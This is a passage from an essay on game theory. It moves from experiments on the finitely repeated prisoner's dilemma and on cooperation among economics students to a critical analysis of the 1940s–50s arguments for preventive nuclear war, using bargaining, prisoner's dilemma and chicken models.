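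In their version, mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection 0. A lone defector gets *a* and a lone cooperator gets *b*, which is negative. If Column gives tit-for-tat a probability of δ, both players cooperate as long as more than

1 + (2*a* − 4*b* + 2δ) / δ

rounds remain, provided they don't settle on an equilibrium when another would leave at least one of them better off and neither worse off. With *a* = 1.5, *b* = −1 and a 10 per cent doubt, the formula gives 73 rounds. It guarantees cooperation for only about the first 27 rounds of a hundred-round game, but for about the first 927 of a thousand, because the length of the uncertain stretch at the end does not depend on the length of the game. The true stretch may be far shorter. Kreps and colleagues noted that if Column were certain of facing tit-for-tat, the formula would still leave room for defection in the last ten rounds, when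 in fact only the last is at risk.

Whether doubt can sustain cooperation depends on what the players doubt. If they wonder only whether the other likes mutual cooperation enough to prefer it to cheating in any single round, both must have this doubt for cooperation to occur, because one-sided doubt leads to constant defection. Even when both have it, cooperation is only one possible equilibrium.

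Cooperation can survive even when both players know that Row is self-regarding. If Row is not sure that Column knows, Row keeps pretending to be cooperative, and Column plays along because doing so benefits Column. To destroy this kind of cooperation, an adviser would have to make Row's type common knowledge, which private briefings can't do. Each player would have to know it, know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

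Doubt about when the game will end has a similar effect. The theoretical paper *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible in equilibrium.

### Testing the reputation theory

Cooperation among the Iowa students stayed above 50 per cent through round 9, whereas in the randomising equilibrium it should have fallen below 10 per cent by round 5. Cooper and colleagues also checked each pair for moves that the theory rules out, such as cooperating again after a defection or cooperating in the last round. Only 3 of 30 pairs passed. When they allowed for altruists as well, about 30 per cent passed.

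Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, concluded the opposite, that players' responses strongly supported the theory. They controlled whether players could build a reputation and altered their beliefs about the chance of meeting an irrational or altruistic opponent. They tested whether cooperation moved in the predicted direction when beliefs changed, while Cooper and colleagues also tested whether individual players made the moves that the equilibrium requires. Players probably respond to the chance of meeting a cooperator without doing anything as delicate as the calculation above.

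In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players to predict what their opponents would do and found the predictions generally accurate, with some systematic errors. Players also expected behaviour to develop differently in games with a known end and games without one. An adviser who told these players to expect defection from the start would have given them a worse forecast than their own.

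### What experience teaches

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments and then ran a larger one at New York University. In each session, students played 20 or 30 short repeated games whose length they knew in advance, and were randomly re-paired before each new game. Every game lasted four rounds for some students and eight for others. Mutual cooperation paid 51 points a round and mutual defection 39. In the "easy" version, a lone defector got 63 and a lone cooperator 22. In the "difficult" version, these payoffs were 87 and 5, which made defecting more tempting and cooperating riskier.

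Comparing constant defection with the grim trigger, Nash's strategy of cooperating until the other player defects, shows how much trust each version requires. In the easy four-round game, the grim trigger earns 24 points more than constant defection against another grim trigger player and 17 points less against a constant defector. It is therefore the better of the two if the chance of meeting a grim trigger player is above 17/41, or 41 per cent. The second column below gives this threshold for each version, and the remaining columns give cooperation rates in the first and second halves of a 30-game session.

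| Version | Chance needed | First round, games 1–15 | First round, games 16–30 | Last round, games 1–15 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29.1% | 19.5% | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49.3% | 57.1% | 7.9% | 4.0% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49.0% | 45.2% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 79.7% | 88.2% | 9.0% | 3.0% |

Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that cooperation would need the same chance of a cooperative partner to be worthwhile in the difficult eight-round game as in the easy four-round game. Over the whole experiment, first-round cooperation in the two games did not differ significantly. Many researchers had supposed that people cooperate more in long games because they can't follow a long chain of backward induction, but in that case the students should have cooperated more in the eight-round game. A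 longer game seems mainly to make a successful start worth more, while the loss from trusting a defector in round 1 stays the same.

By this measure, the 1950 match was an extremely easy setting for cooperation. Over a hundred rounds, Alchian needed only a 2 per cent chance that Williams was playing the grim trigger to have reason to start cooperating, and Williams needed only a 3 per cent chance that Alchian was. Both could have started cooperating with little or no misunderstanding of the game.

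The New York students learned two things from experience, and these moved the averages in opposite directions. At first many of them switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting, but most later settled on cooperating up to some round and defecting afterwards. In the easy eight-round game, the share of play that fitted such a plan rose from 57 to 89 per cent, and there were fewer pointless early defections. The students also learned to defect a little before their opponents. Among pairs that got past round 1, the most common round for the first defection came about one round earlier for every ten games played. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether experience makes people defect sooner, and Embrey and colleagues found that both sides had been looking at mixtures of these two kinds of learning.

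So groups do learn the logic of backward induction, but slowly. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated many more games than anyone could play in a laboratory. First-round cooperation in the easy eight-round game was still above 80 per cent after a thousand games, though it was declining. In the other three versions it soon fell below 10 per cent. When the simulated students from the easy eight-round game faced the difficult payoffs, their cooperation also fell below 10 per cent, in fewer than 50 games. Removing the most cooperative students from the simulations had only a limited effect.

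Projecting from thirty games to a thousand is a large extrapolation, but older work is consistent with it. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. Defectors eventually wiped out cooperation, although some cooperation could flourish for long periods first.

### Playing against machines

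Researchers can remove concern for the opponent by replacing the opponent with a computer. Embrey and colleagues mention that Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) did this in a game where people contribute money to a common pool. Judging by how people played with computers, much of their apparent generosity was better explained by confusion about how to earn the most money than by kindness.

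*Facing the Grim Truth* applied the idea to repeated prisoner's dilemmas against robots whose strategy the players knew, so players had no person to be kind to and no doubt about their opponent's type. Differences in cognitive ability predicted how close players came to the best strategy and how many errors they made. Other personal differences predicted a persistent bias towards cooperation. Good advice might correct the errors, but its effect on the bias is less clear. The bias could be a habit people bring from ordinary life, where cooperating is often sensible.

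### What economics students learn

A course in economics gradually advises students about self-interest. For *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Frank, Gilovich and Regan briefed economics majors and other students extensively on the prisoner's dilemma. Students met in groups of three, talked, and then chose privately whether to cooperate with each of the other two in a single game for real money. Mutual cooperation paid each $2 and mutual defection $1, while a lone defector got $3 and a lone cooperator nothing. The researchers added a random amount to each student's total so that nobody could work out what the others had done. They also used a questionnaire to check that the students understood what each combination of choices would pay.

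Economics majors defected in 60.4 per cent of their choices and other students in 38.8 per cent, so even the economics majors cooperated in about two choices in five. Nobody could retaliate. The students knew the payoffs and had no later round to reason back from, so failure to understand the game can't explain much of their cooperation. However, they had met face to face, unlike the strangers in Iowa.

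Some groups were allowed to promise each other that they would cooperate, though everyone knew that nobody could enforce a promise. In these groups the economics majors defected 28.6 per cent of the time and the others 25.9 per cent, so the gap almost vanished. In theory such promises should have made no difference, but most of the economics majors acted as if bound by a promise, whatever they had learned about dominant strategies.

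The gap in the other groups may have little to do with teaching, since people who are already more self-interested may choose to study economics. There were also more men among the economics majors, and men defected more. After adjusting for sex, year of study and the version of the experiment, Frank and colleagues still estimated that an economics major was 17 percentage points more likely to defect. These adjustments can't remove a difference in character that existed before the students took economics.

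The psychologist Adam Grant, summarising this research, reports that 54 per cent of first- and second-year students outside economics defected, compared with 40 per cent of those in their third and fourth years. The rate did not fall significantly among economics majors. This fits the idea that economics training holds back a change that other students go through, but the comparison is between different students, not the same students over time. Grant also reports that Israeli students who planned to study economics at first valued helpfulness and honesty as much as students in other social sciences did, but that third-year economics students valued them less than first-year ones.

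Other comparisons also have problems. Frank and colleagues describe a 1981 experiment by Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames, in which economics graduate students put 20 per cent of their money into a common pool and other subjects put in 49 per cent. But the other subjects were high-school pupils and undergraduates, half of them female, while economics graduate students at the time were mostly male. In Frank and colleagues' own survey, only seven of the 75 economics professors who answered, or 9.3 per cent, gave nothing to charity, against between 1.1 and 4.2 per cent in other groups of disciplines. The economists reported slightly more hours of volunteer work than the average professor.

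Some researchers reject the claim that economics makes people less cooperative. Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, accepted that economics students look less cooperative in what they say and how they play games. But they considered what people do outside the laboratory a better test, and on that test they judged economics students substantially more cooperative than others. Frey and Meier (2003) considered the literature less uniform than Frank and colleagues had claimed. They cited Carter and Irons, who compared how economics students and others divided $10 and concluded that "economists are born, not made".

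Training may also change which reasons students consider relevant in a game. Etzioni (2015) points out that many more economics students in the 1993 experiment justified their choice by the rules of the game alone, without appealing to fairness. Similarly, when Marwell and Ames asked economics graduate students in an earlier study what a fair contribution would be, more than a third refused to answer or gave replies too complicated to classify. If teaching causes this, it does more than correct faulty reasoning, because a student can understand that defection earns more money and still think that fairness matters, unless someone has given the impression that it is irrelevant.

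### What correct advice would change

A player who cares only about the money is correctly advised to defect in a one-shot game and in the last round of a repeated one. But correct advice gives no reason to break a promise that the player wants to keep, or to stop caring about the other player. An adviser who treats these concerns as mistakes has changed the player's aims.

The best advice about the earlier rounds depends on the opponents. In the difficult eight-round game, Embrey and colleagues estimated that constant defection was the most profitable strategy at both the start and the end of a session. In the easy eight-round game, it was best to hold off defecting until round 7 or 8 in the first game, and until round 5 or 6 in the last. An adviser who recommended the equilibrium strategy of constant defection in the easy game would have cost the client money. Against someone who plans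 to defect first in round 6, constant defection earns 336 points, while cooperating for four rounds and then defecting earns 384.

That better advice can leave both players with fewer points if the opponent also gets it. Two players who both plan to defect first in round 6 earn 372 points each. An adviser can show either of them that defecting in round 5 earns more, then show the other that round 4 is now the better choice, and so on back to round 1. The students in New York took about ten games to move their first defection one round earlier. Advisers who could forecast each other's recommendations might work back to round 1 before the first game, and their clients would then earn 312 points each.

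## The argument for attacking first

Alchian and Williams could punish each other's defections in later rounds. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon imagines two gunslingers who can't. Each would most like to kill the other by stealth, though both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. A man shot in the back can't retaliate, so expecting to live alongside each other for a long time doesn't make either of them safe. The Americans who wanted to attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s thought their country was in a similar position, and that the Soviet Union was also becoming more capable of attacking.

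### Four premises and a calculation

The case for preventive war rests on four premises:

1. War with the Soviet Union is coming anyway.
2. The Soviet Union is gaining on the United States.
3. War now would cost the United States less than war later.
4. No agreement can remove the danger, because Moscow would break it once it was strong enough.

The conclusion that the United States should attack now depends on all four premises. If war might never come, an attack could start a war that would otherwise never happen. If the Soviet Union is not growing stronger, the United States loses nothing by waiting. Even if it is, a later war would not necessarily be worse for the United States, which may be growing stronger too. And if the Soviet Union would keep a disarmament treaty, a treaty could serve the same purpose as a war.

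The simplest calculation compares two losses. Let *L*₁ be American losses in a war now, *L*₂ American losses in a war later, and *q* the probability of a later war if the United States does not attack. Attacking costs *L*₁ for certain. Waiting costs *L*₂ with probability *q* and nothing otherwise, so the expected loss from waiting is *qL*₂. Attacking has the lower expected loss if

*q* > *L*₁ / *L*₂.

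Suppose a war now would kill 5 million Americans and a war later would kill 50 million. The threshold is then 5/50, or 10 per cent. A government that puts the chance of a later war at 20 per cent expects 10 million deaths from waiting, twice as many as from attacking. By this rule it should attack, even though it sees an 80 per cent chance that nobody would die if it waited.

Calling war inevitable means setting *q* to 1. The rule then becomes *L*₁ < *L*₂, which repeats the premise that losses would be smaller in a war now than in a later one. Evidence about Soviet intentions, or about how well deterrence might work, can no longer change the answer. Blair (1957) reports in the *Life* magazine article *Passing of a Great Mind* that von Neumann used to observe, "With the Russians it is not a question of whether but when." If that is true, and if every delay makes the war worse, it is always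 best to attack immediately.

General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, reached the same conclusion through his definition of an act of war. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) recounts that a bombing survey written mainly by Anderson treated building a force for America's eventual destruction as "an overt act of war". By this definition, an enemy building such a force has already begun the war, so destroying the force is self-defence.

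Leaders may find such reasoning persuasive because planning for the worst is part of their job. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a University of Maryland study written for the Pentagon, points out that a cautious leader could see a rival's rearmament, or even its natural population growth, as an attack already under way. It may then seem better to fight now, while the country can win, than to lose a war later.

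### The fear of a worse peace

Fearon's explanation of preventive war does not assume that war is coming. War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there is always some division that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that two governments might still fight, even if they know this and understand each other's strength and aims perfectly, because a government whose power is growing cannot bind itself not to demand more later. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same problem underlies several other kinds of war.

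In a simple two-period model, a declining state and a rising state divide something worth 1 in each period, such as influence over a region. The declining state would win a war with probability *p*₁ now and with the lower probability *p*₂ later. The winner of a war takes everything from then on. Fighting causes losses worth *c* to the declining state and *k* to the rising state.

If the declining state attacks now, it can expect to win both periods' prizes with probability *p*₁, so its payoff is

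2*p*₁ − *c*.

Now suppose it keeps the peace, and the rising state is as generous as it can credibly be. In the first period the rising state can give up everything, which is worth 1. In the second it could fight and expect (1 − *p*₂) − *k*, so it will not settle for less. That leaves at most *p*₂ + *k* for the declining state, whose total payoff from peace is therefore at most

1 + *p*₂ + *k*.

The declining state attacks if war pays more than the best peace it can hope for. Rearranging gives

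2*p*₁ − *p*₂ > 1 + *c* + *k*.

If the declining state would win with probability 0.95 now and 0.5 later, the left-hand side is 1.4, so the state attacks if the two sides' combined costs are less than 0.4, which is 40 per cent of one period's prize, or a fifth of everything at stake. The advantage also has to be large. If the state's chance of winning is 70 per cent now and 50 per cent later, it should keep the peace even if fighting costs nothing, because 2 × 0.7 − 0.5 is less than 1.

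Suppose each side's cost of fighting is 0.1. The declining state expects 1.8 from attacking, and the rising state, with its 5 per cent chance of winning, expects nothing. Both would do better with an agreement that gave the declining state everything now and 0.9 later. But in the second period the rising state could expect 0.4 from fighting, so it would refuse 0.1. The declining state foresees this and attacks, though neither government has made a mistake or misjudged the other.

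The condition for war is easier to meet if the rising state concedes less. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes the demands, and in the second period it leaves the declining state only just willing to give way. In the two-period version, the declining state would then get *p*₂ − *c* in the second period. Its own cost *c* is now subtracted from its payoff whether it fights or not, so it attacks if 2*p*₁ − *p*₂ is above 1, provided *c* is no greater than *p*₂. With the probabilities of 0.95 and 0.5, it would attack even if the two sides' costs came to well over 0.4.

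Powell's version has no last period, and war destroys a fraction *d* of everything at stake for good. If the chance of winning falls by an amount Δ in a single period, and the states care enough about the future, the declining state attacks if

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

A sudden fall in the stronger side's chance of winning, from 0.95 to 0.5, leads to war if fighting would destroy less than about 31 per cent of what is at stake. If the same fall is spread evenly over nine periods, war follows only if fighting would destroy less than about 5 per cent. A slow decline gives the stronger side time to gain concessions that match its strength at each stage. A new weapon that suddenly changes the balance is therefore more dangerous than steady economic growth.

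Fearon stresses that the declining state in his model attacks because it fears the peace it will later have to accept, not because it fears being attacked. His example is Austria in 1914. Russia might have promised not to press too hard in the Balkans once it was stronger, but by then Austria would have had to tolerate a somewhat more aggressive policy, so Russia would have been tempted to pursue one whatever its broader aims. Fearon thinks this reasoning made Berlin more willing to risk a war, but didn't cause the war by itself.

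In the simple calculation, an American adviser who recommends waiting risks 50 million deaths, whereas in the bargaining model waiting leads to more Soviet pressure over places such as Berlin. That might be a serious loss, but only a very strange set of payoffs would make it worse than a war with hydrogen bombs. An adviser can't use the bargaining model to justify a preventive war and also claim that it would prevent the deaths from a later nuclear war, because in that model the later war never happens if the declining state waits.

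The model also implies ways to avoid war. A rising state that fears attack has reason to limit its gains in strength. In the balance-of-power politics of earlier centuries, governments expected a state that gained territory to let its rivals make compensating gains. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, might have had a similar effect if Moscow had accepted it and inspectors could have enforced it. The declining state could also remove its own motive for attacking now by committing to fight later rather than give way, which would keep its bargaining position from collapsing.

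Powell describes another reason to attack, which doesn't depend on decline. Maintaining a force large enough to deter an enemy costs money every year for as long as the enemy remains dangerous. A government might prefer a single attempt to eliminate the threat if the expected cost of that war were lower than the cost of deterring the enemy indefinitely. This comparison depends on the attack eliminating the threat.

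### How the premises hold up

It doesn't take much to overturn the invented example. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest:

| Assumption | Millions of expected deaths from attacking | Millions of expected deaths from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 | 10 |
| Deterrence cuts the chance of a later war to 8% | 5 | 4 |
| Victory leaves a 12% chance of another war, as deadly as the later one | 11 | 10 |
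| A war now kills 15 million Americans | 15 | 10 |
| Soviet deaths also count: 30 million now, 70 million later | 35 | 24 |

The government can lower *q*, the chance of a later war, by building a second-strike force, one able to survive an attack and retaliate. It can raise *q* by frightening the enemy. Gentile found that many American military leaders expected any war with the Soviet Union to begin with a surprise attack on American cities. If Soviet leaders expected the same of Washington, open talk of preventive war gave them a reason to strike first. Schelling called this kind of spiral the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", though Fearon notes Powell's argument that rational adversaries would not fall into it.

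Evidence from the time also suggested that *q* was fairly low. Gentile writes that early American postwar studies concluded that the Soviet Union would avoid a major war with the United States for several years and would enter one only by misjudging the risks. The diplomat George Kennan thought Stalin much less adventurous than Hitler. But according to the Office of Net Assessment study, Russell and Winston Churchill concluded from the 1930s that the democracies should have attacked Hitler early, and that by the same reasoning they should attack Stalin while only the United States had the bomb.

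Waiting gives a government time to find out which kind of enemy it faces. Powell quotes Alexander Cadogan, a senior British official, who thought in 1938 that Germany's seizure of Austria was possibly but not necessarily a step towards expansion in the east. Days before the war began in 1939, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, saw no way to accommodate Hitler if he really wanted land there. Britain had learned what it needed to know, but only after making ever larger concessions. The simple formula leaves out learning because it treats waiting as a single decision that a government can't revisit.

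No Soviet-American war followed, but this doesn't show that *q* was low in 1948, because an event with a 20 per cent chance fails to happen four times in five. The Office of Net Assessment study adds that if nuclear weapons destroy more cities, the case for having attacked in the 1940s will look much stronger.

It was also hard to tell how fast the enemy was gaining. The Soviet bomb arrived earlier than the Americans had expected, but a decade later they overestimated Soviet missile strength. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn’t Occur*, describes how John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour. In September 1961 American intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union had only four working intercontinental missiles, and the United States was ahead by ten to one.

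Even so, war had become deadlier for Americans. Carl Kaysen, who worked out a plan during the 1961 Berlin crisis for attacking Soviet missiles, estimated that between five and thirteen million Americans might die, and that a few surviving Soviet weapons could virtually wipe out New York and Chicago. So the advocates of preventive war were right that a later war would do the United States more harm. Their argument was weaker if they also thought the United States would by then be militarily behind the Soviet Union.

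Victory might not have lasted. In 1949 the Harmon Report, a study prepared for the Joint Chiefs of Staff on atomic attacks against seventy Soviet cities, concluded that bombing would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but would not appreciably weaken the public's will, and might even unite people behind the government. The Soviet Union had taken about four years to build its first bomb, and its scientists would still have known how to build one after their laboratories were destroyed.

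If *r* is the chance of another war after a victory, and that war would be as bad as the one the government fears, attacking costs *L*₁ + *rL*₂. It is better than waiting only if

*q* − *r* > *L*₁ / *L*₂.

So the government needs to know both how great the danger is and how much an attack would reduce it. To bring *r* close to zero, the United States would probably have had to occupy the Soviet Union or inspect it indefinitely, which would have added to *L*₁. This problem does not arise in the bargaining models, where the winner is assumed to keep the prize permanently.

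Estimates of the losses were also uncertain, partly because planners chose what to leave out. According to Field, a full preemptive strike under the American war plan in force in 1961 would kill 285 million Russians and Chinese. This figure covered deaths from blast but not from fire or radiation, and it left out Eastern Europe and fallout deaths elsewhere. A fuller estimate was closer to a billion deaths.

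The estimate of American losses also depended on whether it included allied deaths. Planners in the late 1940s thought the Soviet army could easily overrun much of Western Europe, so allied countries would have suffered heavily in a war that Washington began. A few years later at RAND, James Lipp calculated that using hydrogen bombs on a European battlefield would kill nearly two million people even in the best case, according to American Heritage. Adding allied deaths to *L*₁ raises the threshold unless *L*₂ rises in the same proportion.

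The largest omission, often deliberate, was the other side's losses. *L*₁ and *L*₂ in the simple formula are American losses, so the result is the same whether an attack kills ten thousand Soviet civilians or thirty million. The bargaining model is not much better, since it counts the rising state's costs only because they weaken its position in later bargaining.

Field describes an argument in the winter of 1961 between the RAND analyst William Kaufmann and General Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command. Power said that if two Americans and one Russian were left at the end of the war, "we win." Kaufmann replied that Power had better make sure the two Americans were a man and a woman. Field concludes that advocates of striking first measured victory by which side kept more of its people and assets. By that standard, killing more of the enemy's people counts in favour of an attack.

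### Who made the case

The best-known statement of the argument is one of the hardest to assess. Blair reports that in 1950 von Neumann liked to say, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" If someone then proposed five o'clock, he would answer one o'clock. Blair doesn't give a source or name anyone who heard him say it. Von Neumann could not correct the article, which came out on 25 February 1957, because he had died earlier that month. An essay on the history website Bunk points out that he liked to provoke people and may have said it for effect.

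In Blair's account, von Neumann also said during the dispute over the hydrogen bomb that the question was not whether to build it but when to start calculating. Given the similar wording, his remark about the Russians may have been a habit of speech as much as a considered view.

Blair's account of von Neumann's reasons is better evidence than the joke. Von Neumann thought the world had become too small for nations to run their affairs independently. He believed world government was inevitable and should come soon, but could never come while Soviet communism dominated half the globe. After the defeat of Germany and Japan, he urged the United States to build more powerful atomic weapons and use them before the Soviet Union had its own. By 1950 it was too late for that, since the Soviets had tested a bomb the year before. If Blair has the date right, von Neumann either had a different reason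 by then or thought a small Soviet arsenal still left time to act.

The evidence about John Williams is weaker. Field says that Williams, at RAND, forcefully advocated action to wipe out Soviet atomic capability, but quotes nothing he said or wrote. American Heritage describes his adoration of von Neumann and enthusiasm for game theory at some length, but doesn't mention preventive war. Field may well be right, but without Williams's own words we can't tell which of the four premises he relied on. Williams didn't take the same approach in his game with Alchian, where he mostly cooperated.

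The British philosopher Bertrand Russell left a much better record of his views. Field cites an address Russell gave at the New Commonwealth School in London on 20 November 1948, and the Office of Net Assessment study describes long letters and newspaper pieces making the case. Russell thought the world was lucky that the Americans had got the bomb first. He wanted them to use their monopoly to stop the Soviet Union or anyone else from getting the bomb, and regretted that they were probably too democratic and humane to do it.

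After the Soviet test, Russell became a leading critic of American Cold War policy and tended to deny that he had ever argued for preventive war. The denial was false, as he later admitted, but his change of policy could have been consistent. As the Office of Net Assessment study points out, once the Soviet Union could destroy London or New York, attacking it carried a new risk. In the simple formula, *L*₁ had risen sharply, so a later war had to be more probable than before to justify attacking first.

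General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime atomic bomb project, was the one soldier among the best-known early advocates. In a 1946 memorandum that Field quotes, Groves wrote that if Americans were "ruthlessly realistic", they would not let any foreign power make or possess atomic weapons unless it was a firm ally in which they had absolute confidence. They would destroy any other power's capacity to make such weapons before it could threaten them.

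His conditional phrasing leaves some doubt about whether he was recommending this or describing what a more ruthless country would do. His aim was also narrower than von Neumann's, since he wrote of destroying a country's ability to make atomic weapons, not of replacing its government. His reasoning applied to any untrusted country that started a bomb programme, so it did not depend on war with the Soviet Union being inevitable.

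In 1948 William Laurence, the science correspondent of the *New York Times*, proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to shut down its atomic plants or face all-out nuclear war. Churchill, then out of office, favoured threatening to destroy Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow withdrew from East Germany.

Unlike a surprise attack, an ultimatum can succeed without killing anyone, but if the enemy refuses, the attacker has lost the advantage of surprise. An ultimatum also requires more faith in agreements, because demanding that the Soviets close their plants is pointless unless someone can check that the plants stay closed. In Fearon's terms, Laurence wanted to force the rising state to give up the source of its new strength, which would remove the motive for preventive war if the arrangement held.

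It is disputed whether the Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard advocated preventive war. Field writes that he pressed for it to wipe out Soviet atomic capability, but gives no date and does not quote him. Szilard is better known for trying to stop the United States from using the bomb on Japanese cities without warning and for his later work on arms control. He may have changed his mind, or raised the idea in conversation without endorsing it. Field's sentence alone is not enough evidence to count Szilard as an advocate.

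None of the six gave a payoff matrix, a probability of war or an estimate of losses in the statements that appear in Blair, Field and the Office of Net Assessment study. Field attributes a formal argument to von Neumann, that the standoff was a prisoner's dilemma in which attacking was the dominant strategy, but the reasoning in Blair's article is about history and world government. Von Neumann and Williams had the training to write down a model. Russell was a founder of modern logic, yet he made his case in ordinary prose about the character of the two governments. Fearon and Powell worked out the bargaining version of the argument decades later to explain why states fight, and neither offered it as advice to attack.

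## Whether game theory recommended attack

Field, an economist, supplies the formal argument missing from von Neumann's recorded remarks. Each of the two governments can attack or wait. A government that attacks while the other waits removes a mortal threat and may gain territory or influence. One that waits while the other attacks gets the worst outcome. If both attack, each at least destroys some of the weapons aimed at it. Both prefer peace to war, but each does better by attacking whatever the other does, so attack is the dominant strategy and the standoff is a prisoner's dilemma.

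Unlike Alchian and Williams, two nuclear powers might play only one round, because there may be no second if both attack in the first. Game theorists usually say that selfish players restrain themselves because they hope to cooperate in the future. Field doubts that this hope would restrain enemies who can harm each other far more than they can help each other.

In his account, the case for attacking also depends little on which country is ahead. The stronger country should strike to destroy as much of the enemy's force as it can, and the weaker one should strike because surprise is its best chance and it may lose its weapons if it waits. Each can see that the other has reason to attack, which makes waiting look even worse.

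Field assumes that a rational player is also self-regarding, which for him means preferring more material goods to less and life to death. War follows from these assumptions, but Field is not recommending an attack. No war came, so he concludes that the people in charge did not fit them, since most human beings are reluctant to strike first and inclined to hit back.

The peace shows at most that something in the argument was wrong. The error may have been the assumption of selfishness, as Field thinks, and he can point to strangers cooperating in laboratory dilemmas. The argument may also have used the wrong game to model the conflict. Field mentions this alternative in a footnote, where he says it would mean that von Neumann did not know what he was talking about.

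### What von Neumann may have had in mind

In *Explaining the Long Peace*, the political scientist Zagare (2018) blames the prisoner's dilemma. He first disputes Field's claim that von Neumann indisputably saw the standoff as one. William Poundstone, whose book Field cites for the claim, thought it unlikely that von Neumann or anyone else explicitly saw the conflict that way around 1950, and found a zero-sum game more plausible. The dates support Poundstone, since Flood and Dresher ran their prisoner's dilemma experiment only in January 1950. Von Neumann may well have heard about the game at RAND, but that doesn't show that he applied it to the conflict with Moscow.

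Field's other evidence doesn't settle the matter. In a 1951 letter, von Neumann expected a "total" collision with the Soviet Union but concluded that the United States should arm as fast as possible. Near the end of his life, he told the philosopher Hilary Putnam he was certain that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it. If everyone dies, fighting is no better than letting the enemy win, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma.

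Modeling the conflict as a zero-sum game would not explain von Neumann's impatience to attack either. Schelling (1960) pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that moving first is never an advantage in such a game if the players are rational and fully informed.

Zagare makes the same objection to the prisoner's dilemma. He ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's rank first:

| | B waits | B attacks |
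|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A attacks** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose A chooses first and B sees A's choice before making its own. If A waits, B attacks, because it gets 4 rather than 3. If A attacks, B strikes back, because it gets 2 rather than 1. A therefore gets 1 by waiting and 2 by attacking, so it attacks. Both end up with 2, just as they do when they choose at the same time.

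Zagare goes too far in concluding that nobody can derive a first strike from a prisoner's dilemma, however the two sides play it. A gains nothing by choosing first, so the game can't explain the hurry to attack, but an adviser who accepted these payoffs would still tell A to attack in both versions.

When A chooses first, it still attacks, but attack is no longer its dominant strategy. If B were sure to answer restraint with restraint and attack with attack, A would get 3 by holding back and 2 by attacking. A attacks because it expects B to answer restraint with attack, so the advice now depends on a prediction of what Moscow would do.

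### Adding retaliation

In the simultaneous game, a government that waits while the other attacks cannot respond. Zagare turns to a game he developed with Marc Kilgour that allows a response. Both sides still choose at the same time at first, but if only one attacks, the other then decides whether to retaliate, and retaliation means war. The ranking of the four outcomes stays the same.

| | B waits and would not retaliate | B waits and would retaliate | B attacks |
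|---|---|---|---|
| **A waits and would not retaliate** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A waits and would retaliate** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **A attacks** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

If both governments attack, neither can do better by changing its plan alone, so war is an equilibrium. Peace is now an equilibrium too, because when both wait and would retaliate if attacked, a government that attacks gets 2 instead of 3. The threat to retaliate is credible because a victim gets 2 by retaliating and 1 by giving in. It is therefore subgame perfect for both sides to play "always attack" or for both to play "wait, but retaliate".

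Zagare adds that self-regarding players would reject the war equilibrium, since both prefer the peaceful one. Players don't always reach the outcome they both prefer, but the payoffs here give a better reason to expect peace. Against an enemy that is certain to retaliate, attacking always leads to war and a payoff of 2. Waiting, with a readiness to retaliate, leads to 3 if the enemy also waits and 2 if it attacks, so a government never does worse by waiting.

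This result depends on the generous assumption that the victim can always strike back and will do as well as if it had attacked at the same moment. Zagare therefore also considers a version in which neither side knows whether the other would retaliate. He and Kilgour found three kinds of equilibrium in which both sides could still begin by waiting, and in one of them peace is certain.

### Chicken

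Everything changes if war is worse than defeat. The game is then chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses:

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A attacks** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each side wants to attack if the other will give way, and to give way if the other will attack. If neither side randomises, the game has only two equilibria. In each, one side attacks and the other gives way, so mutual waiting is not an equilibrium.

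Chicken rewards the player who moves first. If A attacks, B gets 1 by striking back or 2 by giving way, so B gives way and A gets 4. Zagare thinks that if von Neumann had any game in mind, it was probably Chicken, since it fits his wish to attack at once. But Zagare is guessing the model from the advice, and the only support for that guess in Field's evidence is von Neumann's remark about everyone dying.

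A player following von Neumann's minimax rule chooses the move with the better worst-case payoff. That move is to attack in the prisoner's dilemma, where the worst payoff is 2 for attacking and 1 for waiting, and to wait in chicken, where those payoffs are reversed.

Chicken also has an equilibrium in which both sides choose at random. If the ranks are treated as quantities, each side attacks half the time. If war is worth −20 to both instead of 1, each attacks only once in 23 times. A government seems unlikely to follow this as advice. A's chance of attacking has to leave B indifferent between attacking and backing down, so it depends on how bad war would be for B. As Zagare notes, this means that the worse war would be for one side, the more likely the other is to back down.

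### The chance of disarming the enemy

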